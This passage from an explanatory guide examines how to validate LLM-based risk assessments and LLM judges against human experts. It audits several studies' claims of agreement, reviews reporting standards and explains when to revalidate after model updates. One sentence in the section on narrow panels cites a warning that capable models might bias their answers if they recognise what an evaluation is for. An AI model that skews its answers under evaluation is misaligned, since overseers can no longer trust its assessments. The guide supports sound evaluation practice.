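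Another problem is that only questions with disagreements were reviewed for rewording. Where the human and simulated numbers were already close, they may also have been answers to different questions, but nobody had a reason to check. The safety team should have someone who hasn't seen any results check the wording of every question. If the team has to change a question later, it should publish the results for both versions.

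### What the rationales reveal

Simulated experts give rationales for their estimates, but checking the rationales is not a substitute for checking the estimates. Lorenz and Fritz had another model sort 1,862 human and simulated rationales by the kinds of reasoning in them. After they accounted for which panel wrote each rationale and which quantity it was about, the kind of reasoning explained only another 1.8% of the variation in the estimates.

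For example, the text from both simulated panels listed the same limits on the number of attackers, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. But GPT-5.1's estimate was 27 attackers and Opus 4.1's was 175. An expert who read only the text would probably have approved both.

Rationales can also leave out an important step. Opus 4.1's private reasoning showed that most of its simulated experts had started from $165,000, but in their written rationales they mentioned only "modest increases" and the like. The safety team should ask for the starting figure, each adjustment, and the result along with the explanation.

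### A narrow panel is not a certain one

In the ransomware study, the simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues say that this could be genuine agreement or just a lack of diversity. A lack of diversity seems more likely, because personas run on the same model mostly share its mistakes. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five security specialists with five copies of the same generic superforecaster, the malware estimates moved by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. Switching from one model to the other moved them by at least 7.8 points.

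Adding more of them doesn't help:

expected squared error of the panel's mean = shared error² + (variance between personas ÷ number of personas)

Suppose five personas give estimates of 33%, 34%, 35%, 36% and 37%, and the true figure is 55%. The 95% interval extends about two points either side of their mean. With 100 personas and the same spread, the interval would shrink to about 0.3 points either side, but the mean would still be 20 points too low.

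Every persona could share an error that is specific to assessing AI risk. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when AI systems estimate the risks of systems like themselves, and note that more capable models might bias their answers if they recognise what an evaluation is for.

Discussion narrows the range of a panel's estimates further. One of Opus 4.1's simulated experts first estimated a ransom of $575,000, saw in the mediator's summary that the others were far lower, and cut its figure to $275,000 because it was an outlier, though it had no new evidence about ransoms. People do this too. After discussion, Panel B's two remaining experts both gave 38% for the hardest malware task, and Panel A's three gave 70%, 70% and 75%. Each panel looked confident, but their averages were 34 percentage points apart.

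In a risk model, this false precision carries through to the total, because the simulation samples from the individual experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues' human panel produced a long tail of very damaging outcomes, which the simulated panel largely lacked. A company that planned only for the simulated panel's range could miss the outcomes it most needs to prepare for.

The safety team can get a wider range by repeating the panel with models from several companies, different wordings of each question, and the benchmark tasks in a different order. It can then publish the whole range of results. Repeating the panel takes little time or money. One run of the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 took about 11 minutes and cost about $11, while the human version took weeks or months. The team should also check the panel's stated intervals on proxies with known answers. If the panel's 95% intervals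 contain the truth only 60% of the time, the team should widen them at least until they contain it 95% of the time on the proxies, and further for a risk that is harder to estimate than any proxy.

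## Auditing a published claim of agreement

Most people who rely on an AI risk assessment won't run a validation study themselves. They will read someone else's, or a one-sentence summary of it in a sales document. A reader can audit such a claim by asking seven questions:

1. **Claim:** What exactly does the model match, and in which sense of "match"?
2. **Cases:** Where did they come from, and did anyone use them to tune the model?
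3. **Panel:** Who were the experts, and how far did they agree before any discussion?
4. **Independence:** Could the experts' ratings have influenced the model's, or the reverse?
5. **Statistic:** Would it reveal a model that is always too high or too low, and how uncertain is it?
6. **High-risk cases:** How many did the model catch, and how many did it miss?
7. **Use:** Did the researchers test the use they recommend?

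Checking in this order saves time because an early failure can make the later numbers irrelevant. For example, if the experts only corrected the model's drafts, there is little point in checking the confidence interval.

### When "underestimates" means "rates lower"

*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) compared five models with 50 volunteers. The models and volunteers read 18 answers in which an invented company described its security, one for each of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security practices. They rated the risk in each answer from 0 to 10. The volunteers' ratings averaged 3.60 and the models' averaged 1.94. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models systematically underestimate risk and should support experts, not replace them.

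The conclusion that the models underestimated risk fails at the first question, because underestimating a risk means rating it below its true value, and an invented company has no true value. The study shows only that the models gave lower ratings than people did. The models' ratings may have been too low, or the people's too high. The researchers made most of the answers positive because real suppliers describe themselves that way, and someone who has read many such questionnaires may discount positive answers. For instance, the company said that it had antimalware software on every device and tested it every quarter. People rated that answer 3.5 on average, and the models rated it 1.3. Some of the gap may also come from how people use a scale with only its two ends labelled.

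*Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (2025), a pilot study, compared how experts and models assessed invented offenders with the HCR-20, a structured guide to judging the risk of violence. The models gave higher scores than the experts. They put more weight on a person's history, while the experts put more on recent improvement. The higher scores don't show that the models overestimate risk, because nobody can check whether an invented offender reoffends. The models also agreed with each other more than the experts did, and the paper suggests that AI analyses could make assessments more consistent. They probably could, but models that all gave too much weight to old offences would be just as consistent.

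The cybersecurity study also has a weak panel. Only 21 of the 50 volunteers worked in information security, including five in risk management, and three volunteers were interns. The choice of panelists matters because the 32 senior staff and specialists gave an average of 3.87, while the other 18 gave 3.12. ChatGPT's average of 2.92 was not significantly lower than the less senior group's (p = 0.319). The paper describes the difference as significant for every model, which is a reason to compare a paper's text with its tables.

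The volunteers also disagreed a lot with one another. Their ratings of an answer had a typical standard deviation of 2.44 points, while the models' average was 1.66 points below theirs, so a typical volunteer was further from the group's average than the models were. These data might have supported a different claim, that the models differ from people no more than people differ from one another.

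The models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the people's, but much of this apparent agreement about which answers are riskier depends on one answer. In that answer, which both groups rated highest, the company admitted that its software inventory covered only 85% of its software and that staff updated it by hand. Without that answer, the correlation calculated from the published averages is 0.66.

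None of the 18 answers describes a badly run company, so the comparison can't show whether the models would recognise one. In a preliminary test, the models responded sensibly to a company that answered "no" to everything, but no people rated that version. The data support only the claim that, on average, five models rated one company's mostly reassuring answers as less risky than a mixed group of technology staff did.

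### A correlation of 0.97

*Automating Cyber Risk Assessment With Public LLMs* (Unal and Celiktas, 2026) reports much closer agreement. Ten senior experts and two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, assessed 15 software vulnerabilities in the context of particular organisations. The models' scores correlated with the experts' median at 0.94 to 0.97. The models took under four seconds per case, while the experts took about six minutes.

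The claim is narrower than the correlation suggests, because the models didn't produce the risk scores themselves. Each model read the material and chose a value for each factor on a list, such as whether a patch exists, and a fixed formula turned those values into a score. Unal and Celiktas say this openly, and the design is probably sensible for a company that wants consistent scores. But the result doesn't show how well a model would match experts if asked directly how risky something is.

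A reader should then find out how the experts reached their scores. If they filled in the same form, one formula produced both sets of scores, and it could hide a lot of disagreement. The formula takes its weights from a survey in which 101 professionals ranked the factors:

weight of the factor ranked *k* = (1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/*M*) ÷ *M*

With *M* = 19 factors for likelihood, the top one gets 19% of the weight and the bottom nine together get 15%. A model's ratings could contradict the experts' on those nine factors and still produce almost the same likelihood.

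The experts agreed with each other so closely that their agreement needs an explanation. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of the reliability of the ten experts' combined scores, was 0.996. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that implies a reliability of about 0.96 for a single expert, compared with 0.27 for the psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses. Very varied cases or a shared form could explain the high agreement.

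An eleventh expert like the other ten should correlate with the panel at about 0.98, and the models fell slightly short of that high standard. With only 15 cases, the difference could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the lower of the models' correlations runs from 0.82 to 0.98.

For a team deciding what to fix first, the order of the vulnerabilities matters more than their scores. The rank correlations were 0.85 to 0.93, which means a vulnerability typically moved about two places in a list of 15. That may be good enough for scheduling repairs, but Unal and Celiktas don't report in their abstract whether the models missed any of the most severe cases, and we can't work that out from a correlation.

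### A model that agrees with itself

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (2025) used 100 real transcripts from a text-message crisis line for young people. Four experts rated each writer's suicide risk on a scale designed for nurses. Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model, did the same with three styles of prompt at three temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's output is.

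The most striking result, an alpha of 1.00, measures how closely the model's repeated answers matched each other. At a temperature of zero, a model picks the most likely next word every time, so it tends to repeat its answers, whether or not they are right.

Even an LLM judge's agreement with itself can be an artifact of caching. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, sent repeated requests to LLM judges through a commercial gateway, and 99.8% of the repeats came back identical because the gateway had stored the first response and returned it again. Anyone who hadn't checked for this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

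The highest alpha between the model and the experts was 0.78, for very high risk, with a prompt that included worked examples. This was the best of nine combinations of prompt and temperature tried on the same 100 transcripts, so it is probably a little too high. The paper acknowledges that the model did poorly on critical items of the scale, and concludes that models should be used only for initial screening.

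The published summary doesn't support the recommendation, even though it sounds cautious. The best combination had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.54 to 0.71, and a program that never flags anyone would score 0.50. A model could score 0.71 by catching 90% of high-risk writers and clearing 52% of the others, which might be good enough for a first screen. It could also score 0.71 by catching 52% and clearing 90%, which would be dangerous because it would miss nearly half of the young people at high risk. At 0.54, a model that caught 90% would clear only 18% of the others. The recommendation should be based on the model's sensitivity for high-risk writers, measured on new transcripts.

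### A sounder study with a narrower use

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) does better on most of the seven questions. It evaluates the LLM judge in VERA-MH, an open-source test of how safely chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. The judge rates the chatbot's behaviour, not the user's risk. Three clinicians independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, without knowing which chatbot they were reading. For each aspect, they could rate the chatbot's behaviour as good, flawed but fairly safe, or having "high potential for harm". If the user had shown no sign of risk, they could mark the aspect as irrelevant.

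The clinicians' alpha with one another was 0.77, and the judge's alpha with their majority verdict was 0.81. The higher figure doesn't show that the judge is better than the clinicians, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's rating. Counting the judge as one more clinician is a fairer comparison. When Bentley and colleagues did this, alpha was 0.76, so the judge agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

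The panel is the weaker part. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and every author held equity in it. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace may have raised the clinicians' agreement. The confidence interval for the judge (0.75 to 0.87) is probably too narrow, because the calculation treated the 90 conversations as unrelated even though they came from only ten invented users, with nine conversations each.

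The results were less impressive on the gravest cases. The majority gave 106 ratings of "high potential for harm", and the four models that Bentley and colleagues tried as the judge each missed between 16 and 24 of them. There is no matching figure for a further clinician, so it is hard to say whether the models did worse than a human would.

How much these errors matter depends on how the judge is used. GPT-4o, the main judge, was too lenient in 61 of its 1,350 comparisons with individual clinicians and too harsh in 53, so its errors nearly cancel out in a chatbot's average score. It is therefore reasonable to use GPT-4o to judge a chatbot's overall performance.

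It would be much less reasonable to use the same judge to monitor live conversations and alert someone to harmful replies. Nearly a quarter of the clinicians' ratings were "high potential for harm", far more than one would hope to see in real use. If 1% of live replies had high potential for harm, and the judge performed roughly as it did in the study, catching 80% of those and wrongly flagging 6% of the rest, only about 12% of its flags would be right. Bentley and colleagues don't recommend this use, and they warn against treating the test as a certificate of safety, but a company that quoted only the 0.81 might make both mistakes.

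### Equal averages

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) set an equivalence margin beforehand in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, which is unusual. They used about 3,000 answers, written by models and by clinicians, to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Six local clinicians and five LLM judges scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including how severe and how likely any harm would be. A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

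The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.1, was equivalent to the clinicians on four criteria. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight. A weighted combination of judges was equivalent on five, but the researchers chose its weights to fit the same clinicians' scores, so it might do worse on new answers.

Even "equivalent on four" is a weaker result than it seems, because the test compares average scores, and averages can match when individual scores don't. If the clinicians give two answers a 1 and a 5, and a judge gives them a 5 and a 1, the averages are identical and the judge is wrong about both. Kappa averaged only 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, compared with 0.32 between clinicians. Testing whether a judge can spot dangerous answers would require counting how many of them the judge spotted.

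For the human scores, two clinicians scored each answer separately, then met a supervisor to settle any difference of more than one point. The researchers didn't keep the first scores, and they dropped 18 cases that the clinicians couldn't settle. Both choices make the clinicians appear to agree more than they did. Williams and colleagues say that they compare the judges with a local consensus, not the full range of clinical opinion.

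The abstract attributes the results to the judges' inability to handle linguistic and cultural context, but the data don't fully support that explanation. Almost every judge gave every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, which makes those scores useless whether the judges or the clinicians were right. The judges didn't fail in the same way on understanding of the local context. When the material was in Kinyarwanda instead of English, Claude's gap from the clinicians grew by only 0.05 points and another judge's gap shrank. The data support the narrower conclusion that none of these judges could replace the clinician panel across the whole rubric with the simple prompt they were given.

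### What a report should disclose

An audit is only possible if the report contains the facts it needs. The most detailed standard for AI developers is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, each with a minimum and a requirement for full credit. Six of them concern grading, and they would suit a validation of risk assessments just as well:

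| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Qualifications and affiliations | How many there were and how the developer recruited them |
| Human grading | Instructions, and whether graders were blinded | Graders per item, and how they settled disagreements |
| Human agreement | Whether it was high | A statistic such as kappa or alpha |
| Automated grader | The base model | Any fine-tuning or other changes |
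| Automated grading | Rubric and instructions | An example prompt, and how the developer combined repeated grades |
| Check on the automated grader | Whether it was compared with experts, another automated grader or nothing | A statistic, and whether it covers all the items or a sample |

STREAM assesses reporting, not the quality of the test, as McCaslin and colleagues stress, so a poor validation can get full marks. A developer that never checked its automated grader gets full credit on the last row if it briefly explains why. In STREAM's example answer for that row, three experts' grades correlate with the grader's at about 0.8, and the experts found no egregious errors when they reviewed its output. A developer could report the same results for a grader that scored every response 20 points too high. In another example answer, the graders excluded the 7% of responses they couldn't agree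 on, which removed some of the hardest cases.

A validation report should therefore include some things that STREAM doesn't ask for. The most useful is a table of the model's ratings against the experts', because readers can calculate most other statistics from it. The report should also give the experts' ratings from before any discussion, the margin and when the researchers set it, and what happened to cases that the model refused to rate. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to score 12 of the sampled responses, so its comparison with the human raters covers fewer cases. If those 12 were the most hazardous, the remaining responses would be an easier test.

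*RealityTest* (2026), a study of whether AI systems admit to being AI, is a good example of disclosure. Two people labelled 305 responses. Their kappa with each other was 0.91, and the automated grader's kappa with the human labels was 0.90. The paper gives results for each type of response and each model, and notes that the grader comes from the same company as one of the models it grades. It also states that the sample had equal numbers of each type, and adjusts the overall score to match the real mix. The paper reports an adjusted F1 of 0.933, but the components give 0.930. Readers can find this trivial slip only because the paper published the components.

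Medical researchers have had such standards for longer. QUADAS-2, a tool for judging diagnostic studies, asks whether the researchers set the threshold in advance, whether they interpreted the test and the reference standard each without knowing the other's result, and whether they included every patient in the analysis. STARD, the reporting standard for these studies, asks for a table of test results against the reference standard, confidence intervals, and details of missing and inconclusive results. STARD-AI extends it to AI systems and asks for more detail on the data and the model. DECIDE-AI covers early trials of AI advice in clinics, and asks researchers to report errors and any changes they made to the system during the trial.

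### How much developers disclose

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three developers' reports with STREAM. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the reports, and seven were met by none. The best-documented single test in each report met a smaller share of the applicable criteria, even counting those met partly: 11 of 20 for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

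None of the reports gave an example question, full details of how the developer got the best performance from the model, or a result that would have disproved its conclusion. The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. The results looked much more worrying when Reed and colleagues added published expert scores. The model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and possibly level with them on the others.

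All three researchers helped write STREAM, so they were checking developers against their own standard. The companies had published these reports before the standard existed, and newer reports may be better. But these reports were chosen for their detail, so typical reports at the time were probably worse.

Anand audited 628 preprints on evaluation with LLM judges and found that fewer than a quarter reported whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. Between 46% and 67% reported any uncertainty, depending on how strictly one counts.

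Anand also shows why a report has to identify the judge it used. When an LLM judge compares AI systems, a longer test averages out the effect of which questions were chosen, but not the judge's preference for particular systems. On MT-Bench, a popular question set, one current judge scoring on a rubric could reach a reliability of at most 0.80, however many questions it graded, and adding a second judge would help more than adding another thousand questions.

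### When to validate again

A validation result applies to one model, one set of instructions and one kind of case. Newer versions have replaced the models in all these studies, so even a perfect study of GPT-4o would provide little evidence about the model a company buys today.

Switching to a new model can reverse the direction of the errors. Given the same instructions and answers to score, Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly six times the Rwandan clinicians' odds of giving a higher score, while GPT-5 had a third of their odds. A newer version from the same company may differ less, but nobody can know without checking.

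The safety team can check that with little work by running the old and new versions on the same reports. If both versions give the same label to 990 of 1,000 reports, overall agreement with the experts can't have changed by more than one percentage point. But sensitivity could still fall sharply. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 reports are high risk and the old version caught 18. If all ten changed labels are on high-risk reports that the old version caught and the new version misses, the new version catches only eight, and sensitivity falls from 90% to 40%.

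To find out which version is better on this sample, experts need to read only the ten reports on which the two differ, because the rest count equally for both. The experts should see these reports without labels, mixed with some of the others. Unlike rechecking only the disputes between a model and its experts, this method has the experts judge two models without favouring either. It does not reveal errors that both versions make, so the team still needs a full validation from time to time.

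In the crisis-line study, prompt style and temperature strongly influenced how well the model matched the experts. The answer format can matter as much. Reed and colleagues describe a virology test on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when each question had one correct choice. When the models had to find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A team that changes its labels from "high risk" and "not high risk" to a five-point scale has a new assessment to validate, even if nothing else changes.

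Comparing two versions of an AI judge on old reports won't reveal problems that appear only in new ones. The VERA-MH judge had an alpha of 0.92 with the clinicians on conversations with GPT-4o but 0.71 on those with Gemini 3, so validating it on GPT-4o alone would have overstated its agreement on Gemini 3. The developers have since changed how the simulated users remember a conversation, and they say later versions of the test need their own validation.

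*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) includes a modest recheck. The researchers had validated an LLM judge on one group of models and wanted to use it on newer ones, so they labelled some of the newer models' responses themselves. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Sonnet 5 in the study, they labelled a further sample and reported it separately. On some measures kappa was 0 because either the judge or the researchers had given every response the same label, so a recheck needs enough examples of each label.

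If the company adopts a new policy that any use of an outside server is high risk, the old expert labels are wrong even though the model hasn't changed. The experts have to relabel the affected reports before anyone can test the model against the new labels.

A provider may update a model without changing its name, so the team should use a fixed version where it can, and store the exact version, the full prompt and the date with every assessment. Where it can't fix the version, it can run the same 200 old reports every week and count how many labels change. It should first measure how many labels change between runs when the model hasn't been updated, and make sure the responses are new, not stored copies. If the count jumps, experts should go back to marking the reports themselves until they have checked the new version.
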